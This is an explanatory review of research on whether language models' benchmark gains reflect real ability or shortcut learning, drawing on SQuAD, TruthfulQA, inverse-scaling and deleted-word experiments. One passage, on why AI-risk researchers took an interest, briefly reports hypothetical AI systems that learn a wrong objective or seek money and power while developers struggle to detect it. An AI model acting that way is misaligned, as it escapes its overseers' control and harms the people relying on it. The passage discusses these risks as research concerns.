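| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| The researchers | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |

Miller and colleagues used the new Wikipedia questions to check for overfitting to the SQuAD test set. Research groups had been submitting systems to the same test for years, and each could keep whatever happened to raise its score. If that had inflated the results, the newest systems should have lost the most on the new questions. They did not, and the team found no sign of this kind of overfitting.

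On Amazon reviews, the systems lost an average of 17.4 points, while the researchers lost only 3.0. XLNet matched the researchers on SQuAD but scored more than ten points below them on Amazon, so its human-level SQuAD score was a poor guide to its performance on other text.

Yet improvements on SQuAD carried over to other tests. Across systems, each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.36 extra points on Amazon and about 1.5 on Jia and Liang's adversarial tests, though individual systems varied more around the trend on the adversarial tests. From BiDAF to BERT, the SQuAD score rose by 15.5 points and the Amazon score by 24.6. Gains that came only from learning SQuAD's peculiarities would not have raised scores on the other tests in this way.

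The study gives less support to the idea that more labelled data makes models robust. Miller and colleagues also tested systems trained on six question-answering datasets. The best of these systems did better on Reddit and Amazon than any system trained on SQuAD alone, but many showed little or no extra robustness. One version of XLNet lost nearly ten points on the *New York Times*, where BERT lost about two and other versions of XLNet did much better. This result is better evidence than the experiment Linzen cited for his claim that models behave unpredictably on data unlike their training data.

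### Failed prompts and missing abilities

Much of the criticism of GPT-3 consisted of prompts that it had answered badly. Branwen replied in essays from 2020 that sampling from a model can prove that it has some piece of knowledge but cannot prove that it lacks it. GPT-3 produces a likely continuation of its prompt, so a bad answer may only mean that the prompt made one likely. For example, critics had noticed that GPT-3 gave serious answers to nonsense questions. Other users then wrote prompts in which the answerer was supposed to object to nonsense, and GPT-3 often did.

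The experiments on example order a year later largely support Branwen, since merely reordering a prompt could turn a failure into a success. Bowman and Chris Potts, a linguist at Stanford, found something similar in 2022. Bowman maintained that language models could reason about negation, and Potts that they could not. They recount in Potts (2023), *Podcast episode*, that both turned out to be right. The models succeeded when the problem was part of a natural story for them to continue, and failed when Potts asked them to reason as a semanticist would. Potts added that he would not trust such a model with a legal contract, which is very different from a natural story.

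Taken literally, Branwen's principle makes a claim of ability impossible to refute, because there is always another prompt to try. But repeated failure is still evidence. Suppose a share *q* of all reasonable prompts would bring out the ability. The probability that *n* randomly chosen prompts all fail is then (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 1% when *q* is 20% and *n* is 20. Twenty failures are thus good evidence that most reasonable prompts do not work, though they cannot rule out a rare one that does. An ability that hardly any prompt brings out is also of little use to someone who wants to use the model.

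The other half of the principle, that a correct answer proves the presence of knowledge, is also too generous. It holds only if the model could not have got the answer another way, and the work on shortcuts had shown that models often could. Researchers can make both kinds of claim testable by writing their prompts in advance, or by developing them on one set of items and reporting the score on another.

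### Broader and harder tests

Other researchers agreed that the existing benchmarks were weak and built larger ones. This was only partly a reply to the sceptics, since the new tests could also show how much models still had to improve.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, consists of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics. Many come from practice questions for real examinations. Random guessing would score about 25%. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about 25% or 26%, and the largest scored 43.9% with five examples in the prompt. The designers estimated that experts in each subject would score about 90%. Both sides could cite the result in 2020, because only the largest model scored well above chance and it was still far behind the experts. OpenAI reported a score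 of 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023.

BIG-bench, released in 2022, is a collection of 204 tasks from some 450 researchers. Its organisers found that larger models performed better, but still poorly compared with people. On some tasks the improvement was gradual, and on others it came suddenly at a certain size. Social bias tended to increase with size when the context was ambiguous, though prompting could reduce it.

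These tests have one advantage over SNLI and MultiNLI. As Bowman told Potts, he and his colleagues had needed half a million sentence pairs to train models on SNLI, whereas most BIG-bench tasks have no training examples. On those tasks, a model cannot learn from a training set that "sleeping" signals contradiction. It can still use shortcuts learned elsewhere, such as favoring fluent answers, and its pretraining data may include public test questions. Breadth also does not answer the objection of Raji and colleagues that adding tasks to a benchmark does not make it a test of general ability.

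### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Larger models did not improve at everything, which made scaling harder to defend. The best-known exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, who designed it, reported in 2021 that the largest models were generally the least truthful. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the 817 questions, compared with 94% for people. The researchers' explanation was that people often repeat misconceptions in writing, so a model that predicts text better will also reproduce misconceptions better. This is an argument against scaling up text prediction in particular, because the training rewards the wrong answer.

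However, the designers had partly selected the questions for this result. They tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. This selection puts the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage against smaller versions, for the reason Bowman gives about tests built from a model's errors. Other families of models showed the same trend, so the selection does not fully explain it. But the trend did not continue with DeepMind's Gopher, which stayed near chance on the multiple-choice version at its smaller sizes, then scored more than 20 points above chance at 280 billion parameters.

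Ethan Perez, Bowman and others looked for more such tasks. They first searched among themselves, and Bowman told Potts that every case they found was "tricky and subtle". In 2022 they opened the search to the public with a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize. It ran for five or six months, and the organisers had written the judging criteria in advance. They awarded 11 third prizes, but no entry met the criteria for first prize, which required a discovery important enough to change how people think about scaling.

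One of the winning tasks, hindsight neglect, comes close to demonstrating shortcut learning in a prompt. Each item describes a bet and its outcome, and the model has to say whether taking the bet was the right decision. The answer depends on the expected value. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $50 and a 10% chance of winning $5 is worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 50, or −$44.50, so taking it is wrong even if the person wins. In the prompt's solved examples, all the good bets win and all the bad ones lose, so the outcome alone predicts the right answer, but this rule fails on the test item. Larger models did worse because they were better at picking up the simple rule.

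Google researchers led by Jason Wei then tested the 11 winning tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with about five times as much computation as the models in the contest. Accuracy still fell steadily with model size on only four tasks. On six, it fell at first and then rose in the largest model, and on the remaining one it improved with size. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had reversed the trend on the hindsight neglect task as well.

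These reversals weaken the case that scaling has built-in failures, but they also count against naive extrapolation by scaling's defenders. Over a wide range of sizes, larger models were better at using the shortcut and worse at judging the bet. Nobody could have known from that range alone that the curve would reverse, and four of the curves had not reversed.

### Why people worried about AI risk took an interest

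Bowman argued that even people who fear powerful AI should want accurate evidence about language models, rather than evidence that the models are weaker than they look. He gave one reason about existing systems and another about future ones.

Bowman thinks that researchers who play down a language model's abilities to discourage its use may achieve the opposite. A company that uses the model can see for itself whether it is useful. If researchers say that the model understands nothing, the company has little reason to believe them when they add that it is biased or harmful, even if they are right about that. His argument is plausible, but he gives no case in which this happened.

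He argues that governments and researchers will not prepare for capable systems if experts tell them there is no real progress. He summarises several worries from the literature on AI risk. The organisations that build such systems might become too powerful for anyone to hold to account. A system might learn a slightly wrong version of its objective, or seek money and power as a means to a harmless goal, and its developers might struggle to spot these faults. He writes that none of these arguments is conclusive, but that as far as he knew, nobody had refuted them in any simple way.

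One of these worries is connected to shortcuts, because a more capable system that had learned the wrong rule could do more damage when the rule failed. Evidence of shortcut learning can therefore be a reason to worry about AI as well as to doubt its progress.

Bowman also noted that one foundation had spent over $200 million on such risks, while most researchers in language processing had little contact with the people doing this work. If the worries were sound, he thought the field should favour research on interpretability, control and evaluation over scaling, and push for better oversight of large projects. If they were mistaken, he thought it would be valuable to say so before they led to misguided regulation. It would therefore be misleading to call him an advocate of scaling, since he took its successes seriously partly because he wanted people to be ready for them.

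### Objections to the charge of underclaiming

In the paper, Bowman thanks contributors to the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss risks from advanced AI. One reader who saw a draft there accepted his criticism of particular papers but not his explanation that underclaiming was a misguided response to hype. The commenter thought underclaiming was common across many academic fields, including some with little or no hype, because authors benefit from making earlier methods look bad. Several of Bowman's examples come from papers that describe a weakness to present a fix for it. The commenter pointed out that it would be strange to combat hype by saying that language systems cannot do something and then announcing a system that can. As for the review that called the 2017 systems state of the art, the commenter thought it was more likely careless.

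Another comment gave an example of the same incentive. The developers of Delphi, a model trained on a very large set of moral judgments, reported that it was 91% accurate, while GPT-3 scored 52%, which is about chance. But GPT-3 had received no examples in the prompt, and with a few it reached about 84%. Bowman conceded that his account of the authors' motives had been a little too charitable.

One reader asked whether there was evidence from the history of other fields that underclaiming does harm. Bowman replied that there were probably comparable cases but that he knew of no good ones. The reader also asked whether a technology's effects might grow because more people use it, not only because it improves. If so, an accurate picture of what models can do would be only part of the preparation Bowman wanted.

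Potts, who had supervised Bowman's doctorate, objected that he regularly received messages from people who wanted to use research software for purposes it could not serve. He gave the hypothetical example of someone judging job applications with a model trained on film reviews. In such cases he felt tempted to say flatly that it would not work, even if that was too pessimistic, because it might prevent real harm. Bowman answered that he had written for other researchers, not for the public, and that one could use proper evidence to show that such a project would go wrong. Potts also said he winced both when colleagues cited a 2017 paper to show that models cannot handle negation and when they wrote that models had solved part-of-speech tagging.

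## Were the gains illusory or the tests weak?

By 2021, critics of benchmarks and the developers of GPT-3 agreed that superficial cues had raised scores on language tests. They disagreed about what this meant for the gains of larger models. The gains could be illusory or real but smaller than the scores suggested, or the tests could be too weak to show which.

### The sceptical argument and its rivals

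The case for calling the gains illusory has four steps:

1. Models owed their high scores on language tests to superficial cues.
2. Using such cues is not the ability that the tests are supposed to measure.
3. Larger models scored higher because they were better at using the cues.
4. The gains of larger models were therefore not gains in that ability.

Few sceptics stated all of this. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, probably came closest. They described the striking gains of large language models (LMs) on tests of understanding, then wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place in LM-driven approaches to these tasks". Their experimental evidence was Niven and Kao's result on the argument test ARCT and the low scores Le Bras and colleagues had reported on filtered data. They asked whether researchers learn anything about machine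 understanding from a model that can "cheat its way through tests meant to require language understanding". They worried mainly that time spent on beating such tests is not available for other approaches.

Bender and colleagues' statement about understanding goes further than the experiments they cited, which covered only a few fine-tuned models. They also relied on Bender and Koller's argument that text alone cannot teach a model meaning. That argument would apply even to a model that passed a perfect test, so evidence about flawed tests cannot settle it.

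Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, made the weaker claim that models often score well on a dataset "without properly learning the intended task", and they proposed better training as the remedy. In their *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), a training method that discouraged models from exploiting biases raised accuracy on HANS, the test of word-overlap heuristics, by 7 points without lowering accuracy on the original test. The model evidently could have reached its original score while relying less on overlap, though it may have needed other cues.

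*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) states that the more language models advance, "the better they are at learning statistical patterns in datasets", and calls this a problem if such patterns let a model bypass linguistic competence.

A rival interpretation is that the experiments discredited the tests but did not settle what the models could do. If a model can get an item right either by understanding it or by using a cue, a right answer does not show which it did. Neither a high score nor the presence of a cue is then good evidence of whether the model understands. An intermediate interpretation is that cues inflated the scores but the rankings were still sound, so a better score still meant a better model.

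If the gains were illusory, higher-scoring models should lose their lead on tests where the old cues do not work. If the benchmarks only inflated scores, those models should score lower on such tests but keep their lead.

### What researchers believed in 2022

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people working in natural language processing (NLP) for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Respondents split almost exactly in half on whether language models understand language, and also on whether the field's problems require linguistic structure and inductive bias (assumptions that designers build into a model).

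The survey also asked respondents to predict one another's answers. They greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that scaling could solve real-world problems and that benchmarks were useful, and they underestimated support for linguistic structure. Some of the dispute may therefore have been about an optimism about scale that fewer researchers held than either side thought, although a few large laboratories could act on it whatever most researchers believed.

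### Do the gains carry over to fresh questions?

Miller and colleagues tested SQuAD systems on new text, running each one exactly as its developers had submitted it, so none could adapt to the new questions. Scores on Amazon reviews were lower, but the order of the systems hardly changed.

| System | Rank on SQuAD | Rank on Amazon reviews | Points lost on Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 1 | 5 | 13.4 |
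| XLNet-123 | 2 | 2 | 9.2 |
| BERT large | 8 | 8 | 11.9 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 45 | 43 | 16.7 |
| Jenga | 67 | 65 | 18.7 |
| BiDAF, one version | 93 | 95 | 21.0 |

A straight line fitted to the SQuAD scores accounts for 89% of the variation in the Amazon scores. The lowest-ranked systems also lost the most points from SQuAD to Amazon. This pattern is partly a ceiling effect, because a point is harder to gain near 95 than near 77. The line fits better on a scale that adjusts for this.

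One would expect this result if the scores were inflated but the rankings were sound. However, the crowd workers wrote the new questions with the paragraph in front of them, as SQuAD's workers had, and such questions tend to share words with the sentence that contains the answer. A system that had learned to match words could do the same on Amazon reviews, so the gains could still have come from a shortcut that works on all the test sets. The improvement on Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, where matching words leads to the wrong answer, makes it less likely that such a shortcut explains all the gains.

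### The same methods on 32 benchmarks

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, compared methods instead of finished systems. They took 20 methods from 2016 to 2020, some with pretraining and some without, and trained and tested each one separately on 32 question-answering benchmarks. They then measured how similarly two benchmarks rank the methods, mainly by Kendall's τ:

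τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Here *C* is the number of pairs of methods that both benchmarks rank in the same order, and *D* is the number they rank in opposite orders. Twenty methods make 190 pairs, so a τ of 0.8, which Liu and colleagues treat as roughly the threshold for high agreement, means that the benchmarks agree on 171 pairs and disagree on 19.

The ranking of methods on SQuAD had a τ of 0.87 with their ranking on NewsQA, whose question writers saw only bullet-point summaries of the articles. The τ was 0.84 with NaturalQuestions, which takes its questions from search logs, and 0.77 with DROP, which focuses on numerical reasoning. People wrote these questions in quite different circumstances, so the datasets are unlikely to share all their cues. Most of the evidence for the methods had come from SQuAD, but their advantages extended to the other datasets.

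Liu and colleagues next looked for the simplest test that would still rank methods as SQuAD does. In one artificial benchmark, each passage is 150 random words. To make a question, a program takes the words around the answer, replaces some with related words, shuffles them slightly and drops a few. The passage has no meaning, so a model can only look for words that resemble those in the question. This test ranked methods without pretraining much as SQuAD does.

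This is a serious point for the sceptics about the years before BERT. A model could have led on SQuAD then only because it was better at matching similar words. But pretraining did not improve performance on the random passages, whereas on SQuAD the share of answers that exactly matched the official ones rose from 73.0% for the best method without pretraining to 81.5% for BERT base and 89.1% for the largest ALBERT. The gains from pretraining must therefore have come from something that matching random words does not require.

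A second artificial benchmark suggests what some of the progress was. Its passages are lists of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and each question restates one fact with an element missing. The question may use another name for a person or place, reverse the relation between two things, or refer to NASA as a space agency. Methods ranked much as they did on SQuAD, with or without pretraining. Knowing that NASA is a space agency is a legitimate part of reading, but a model could learn many such facts and still be bad at following an argument.

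Agreement between rankings is limited evidence of ability. Each method was trained on every benchmark's own examples before being tested, so a method that merely found cues faster could rank higher on every benchmark. The systems Miller and colleagues tested could not gain this advantage because nobody retrained them.

Agreement was also not always high. On bAbI, a set of short artificial stories, most methods scored either almost perfectly or close to chance, which left little to rank. On ReCoRD, whose makers had removed every question that a strong system without pretraining could answer, the weaker methods ranked differently than on SQuAD but the stronger ones did not. We would expect something like this from Bowman's argument about tests built from a model's errors.

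### When is a correlation spurious?

The sceptical argument also needs a clear distinction between using a cue and having the ability. Researchers who tried to define this distinction in 2021 and 2022 found that dataset statistics are not enough to do so.

Gardner and colleagues argued that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label on its own. They call a task a competency problem if *p*(*label* | *word*) is the same for every label. By this strict standard, the link between "amazing" and positive film reviews is spurious, because the word can also appear after a negation or in a sarcastic remark. They accept that someone who only wants an accurate classifier should use the word, but they think a test of understanding has to control for it.

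They also showed why large datasets rarely meet the condition. Suppose that half of all possible reviews with "amazing" are positive, but whoever collects the data rejects a negative one with probability *r* and draws another. For every half that is positive, a share (1 − *r*)/2 that is negative survives, so the proportion of positive reviews becomes

(1/2) / [1/2 + (1 − *r*)/2] = 1 / (2 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.1, this is 52.6%. Collecting more reviews in the same way does not bring the figure back to 50%. It only makes the bias easier to detect, as the test statistic shows:

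*z* = (*p̂* − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / √(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/*n*)

Here *p̂* is the observed proportion, *p*<sub>0</sub> is the proportion expected without bias and *n* is the number of times the word occurs. If *p̂* is 52.6%, *z* is about 0.5 for 100 occurrences and 5.3 for 10,000. The threshold for significance is about 5 when researchers test 28,000 words at once, as Gardner and colleagues did for SNLI. A model can learn the bias even if *z* is below that threshold, but a larger dataset gives the model more evidence of the bias.

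A later study found far more cues in SNLI than the 2018 studies had listed. Even "for" and "to" are linked to the neutral label, and "there" and "near" to entailment. The researchers then gave single words as inputs to an ALBERT model that had been trained on SNLI. The model assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the word was strongly linked to that label than when the word had the weakest link. This supports the view that models learn even slight cues, although the researchers acknowledge that single-word inputs may not show how a model treats the same words in a normal sentence.

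Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected that this definition treats very different correlations alike. In his example, reviewers who like pizza and dislike sushi write sentences such as "The pizza was amazing". The combinations have these probabilities:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If the correlation α between "pizza" and a positive label is 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive, so the word predicts the label. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" would not change whether a sentence is positive. Such a correlation is dangerous because other reviewers may prefer sushi, which would reverse the sign of α. "Amazing" also predicts a positive label, but replacing it with "greasy" does change the label, and other reviewers are unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult.

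He also constructed the opposite case, a dataset with equal numbers of sentences saying that the pizza "was delicious", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Half the sentences containing "delicious" are positive, as are half of those containing "wasn't", so no single word predicts the label and the dataset meets the strict condition. But the label still depends on both words, since changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein points out that only this exact balance makes both words uninformative. In any other mixture of negated and plain sentences, at least one of the two words predicts the label, even without any real bias in the dataset.

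He concludes that researchers need to know something about the task before they can call a correlation spurious. For instance, a film review should receive the same label whoever the actors are, and researchers can test this by changing the names. But neither the statistical condition nor the causal one identifies "not" as spurious, although it was one of the cues that had started the research on NLI, because adding or removing "not" in a hypothesis can change the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features of this kind, on which the right label partly depends, are more common in language tasks than features like "pizza". A model has to learn to combine them with everything else in the sentence rather than ignore them.

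Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argued in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing a dataset too little leaves spurious correlations in it, while balancing it too much discards meaningful information. In Eisenstein's four sentences, pairs of words such as "wasn't delicious" still predict the label perfectly after single words are balanced. To balance the pairs as well, a designer would need as many positive as negative reviews containing "wasn't delicious", which would remove the information that a reader uses to understand the sentence.

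Finding a word that predicts the label is not enough to show that a model lacks the intended ability. Sceptics also need cases where the model predicts the label associated with that word even though the rest of the input supports a different one. They had such cases for BERT, in the negated claims of ARCT and the swapped subjects and objects of HANS, but each involved particular models trained on particular data.

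### Scores that survive without the nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for the same problem in models from 2024 to 2026 by deleting words that a reader would need. Removing the nouns, for example, turns "The lawyer thanked the judge" into "The thanked the". Earlier work had found that people could hardly label many such items, while fine-tuned models still labelled a large share correctly.

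To compare models with different scores on intact text, they calculated how much of its above-chance accuracy each one retained:

*R* = 100 × (*s*<sub>altered</sub> − *c*) / (*s*<sub>intact</sub> − *c*)

Here *s* is accuracy and *c* is chance. A fine-tuned RoBERTa base scored 87.8% on MultiNLI and 72.8% with the nouns removed. With three labels, chance is 33.3%, so *R* is 100 × 39.5/54.5, or about 72. The model therefore kept nearly three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

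| Model | MultiNLI, no nouns | Adversarial NLI, no nouns | MultiNLI, no verbs | Adversarial NLI, no verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 | 81 | 66 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 79 | 49 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 76 | 50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 74 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 71 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 64 | 58 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 66 | 56 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 50 | 47 |
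| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 60 | 68 |

The figures are values of *R*. For Adversarial NLI, they are averaged over the three rounds, and the fine-tuned model is RoBERTa large. The models that answer without reasoning first all kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI. Shuffling the words had a similar effect, with OLMo 3 32B keeping 52% on MultiNLI and 2% on Adversarial NLI.

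Altered inputs also push models towards one answer. When the nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MultiNLI items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this where they could by subtracting each label's average score over all items before choosing the highest. Zhao and colleagues had used a similar calibration for prompts. The correction raised DeepSeek's *R* on MultiNLI from 22 to 49, so a large part of the apparent loss came from a shift in its answers rather than from missing information.

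They attribute the difference between the benchmarks to cues in MultiNLI that survive the deletion. Part of the difference may also come from what the items are about. Adversarial NLI depends more on specific facts, so removing nouns may destroy more of the evidence. When numbers were deleted, the open models kept 96% to 98% of their performance on MultiNLI but only 65% to 71% on Adversarial NLI. The smaller difference between the benchmarks when verbs are missing also fits this explanation.

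### Had the models memorised MultiNLI?

MultiNLI has been online for years, so a model might recognise an item even with its nouns missing. In one of several tests of this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one word of each item and had Qwen3.8-27B restore it. The model found the exact word in 43% to 70% of the sentence pairs, but mostly by copying it from the other sentence. When they hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%, and MultiNLI's rate did not stand out from Adversarial NLI's.

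They also measured the probability OLMo 3 32B assigned to the rarest words in each item, since a model usually gives higher probability to text it has trained on. The most familiar items by this measure came from the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI, whose passages are from Wikipedia. Similarly, the training text for OLMo's predecessor contained the passages of most of these items but only 21% of MultiNLI's premises. If familiar text protected a model against missing words, Adversarial NLI should have been more robust than MultiNLI.

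Finally, they compared items whose premises occur in that training text with items whose premises do not. Seven of 80 comparisons across models, tasks and kinds of alteration showed a difference distinguishable from zero at the 95% level, some in each direction. About four would be expected by chance. The checks are good evidence against memorisation as the main explanation for the open models' results. Memorisation of MultiNLI remains possible for the closed models, whose training data outsiders cannot search.

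### New items with and without cues

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built a test of 368 new items that no model could have memorised. They took premises from Wikipedia pages written after September 1, 2026, and had two models that were not part of the comparison, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, write most of the hypotheses. The hypotheses in 168 items follow MultiNLI's original instructions and examples, while those in another 148 follow instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 items pair an early version of a Wikipedia sentence with a later one. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without knowing the intended labels, and the researchers kept only the items on which everyone agreed with the intended label.

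A simple classifier trained on MultiNLI's hypotheses and given no premises correctly labelled 65.5% of the items in MultiNLI's style, but only 41.9% of the cue-free items. The table shows *R* for both kinds of item.

| Model | No nouns: MultiNLI style | No nouns: cue-free | Only nouns and verbs: MultiNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
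| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on items written in MultiNLI's style. The items were new and their premises came from the same sources, so neither memorisation nor a difference in subject matter easily explains this. However, the models were all tested on the same small set of items, so their agreement does not count as eight separate confirmations. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, and most items had only one annotator.

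The order reversed when the program kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "never". Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take this as a sign that those words carry the cues. It is weaker evidence than the result without nouns, for the reason Eisenstein gives. "Not" may be what makes a hypothesis contradict its premise, so a model that understood the sentence perfectly would also do worse without it.

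On intact text, the models correctly labelled between 93% and 98% of the cue-free items. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that current models succeed at inference only through the known cues, although the items are easy and volunteers agreed on them. The result fits the view that the older test, MultiNLI, was weak. A model can do well on it by drawing the inference or, on many items, by using cues in the wording, and the score does not distinguish the two.

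A model may also do well without the evidence because it already knows the answers, rather than because it relies on cues. In BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with supporting passages, a classifier that saw only the yes-or-no questions did no better than always giving the more common answer. Yet without any passage, five language models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, measured by how well they ranked questions whose answer was "yes" above those whose answer was "no". The models most likely knew the answers already.

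### Does a larger model rely more on cues?

The two OLMo 3 models were trained on the same data, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of the claim that scale mainly improves the use of cues. The larger model scores 10 points higher on intact Adversarial NLI, but both keep about the same share of their MultiNLI performance when nouns are removed (70% and 68%). If the extra parameters mainly helped exploit the remaining cues, we would expect a wider difference on MultiNLI and a smaller gain on Adversarial NLI, where cues are weaker.

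Some of the detailed results favour the sceptics. With the premise missing, the 32-billion-parameter model kept 39% on MultiNLI and 30% on Adversarial NLI, compared with 32% and 24% for the 7-billion-parameter model. When nouns were missing, the larger model lost 7.5 points less on MultiNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the rest, while the smaller model lost 4.0 points less. The larger model thus gets somewhat more out of the hypothesis alone, through cues or background knowledge. By a rough calculation, this could account for less than half of its lead on Adversarial NLI.

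With nouns removed, the reasoning model Grok 4.7 kept almost as much of its accuracy on Adversarial NLI (38%) as on MultiNLI (43%). Every other model except Mistral Large 3 kept about twice as much or more on MultiNLI as on Adversarial NLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution about Grok's result because they tested only one reasoning model, on few items, and its provider does not release the answer scores they needed to correct for a preference for one label. On the new items, Grok behaved like the other models. It kept more of its accuracy when the hypotheses were in MultiNLI's style, and it lost 23 points less on items that the hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on items the classifier could not.
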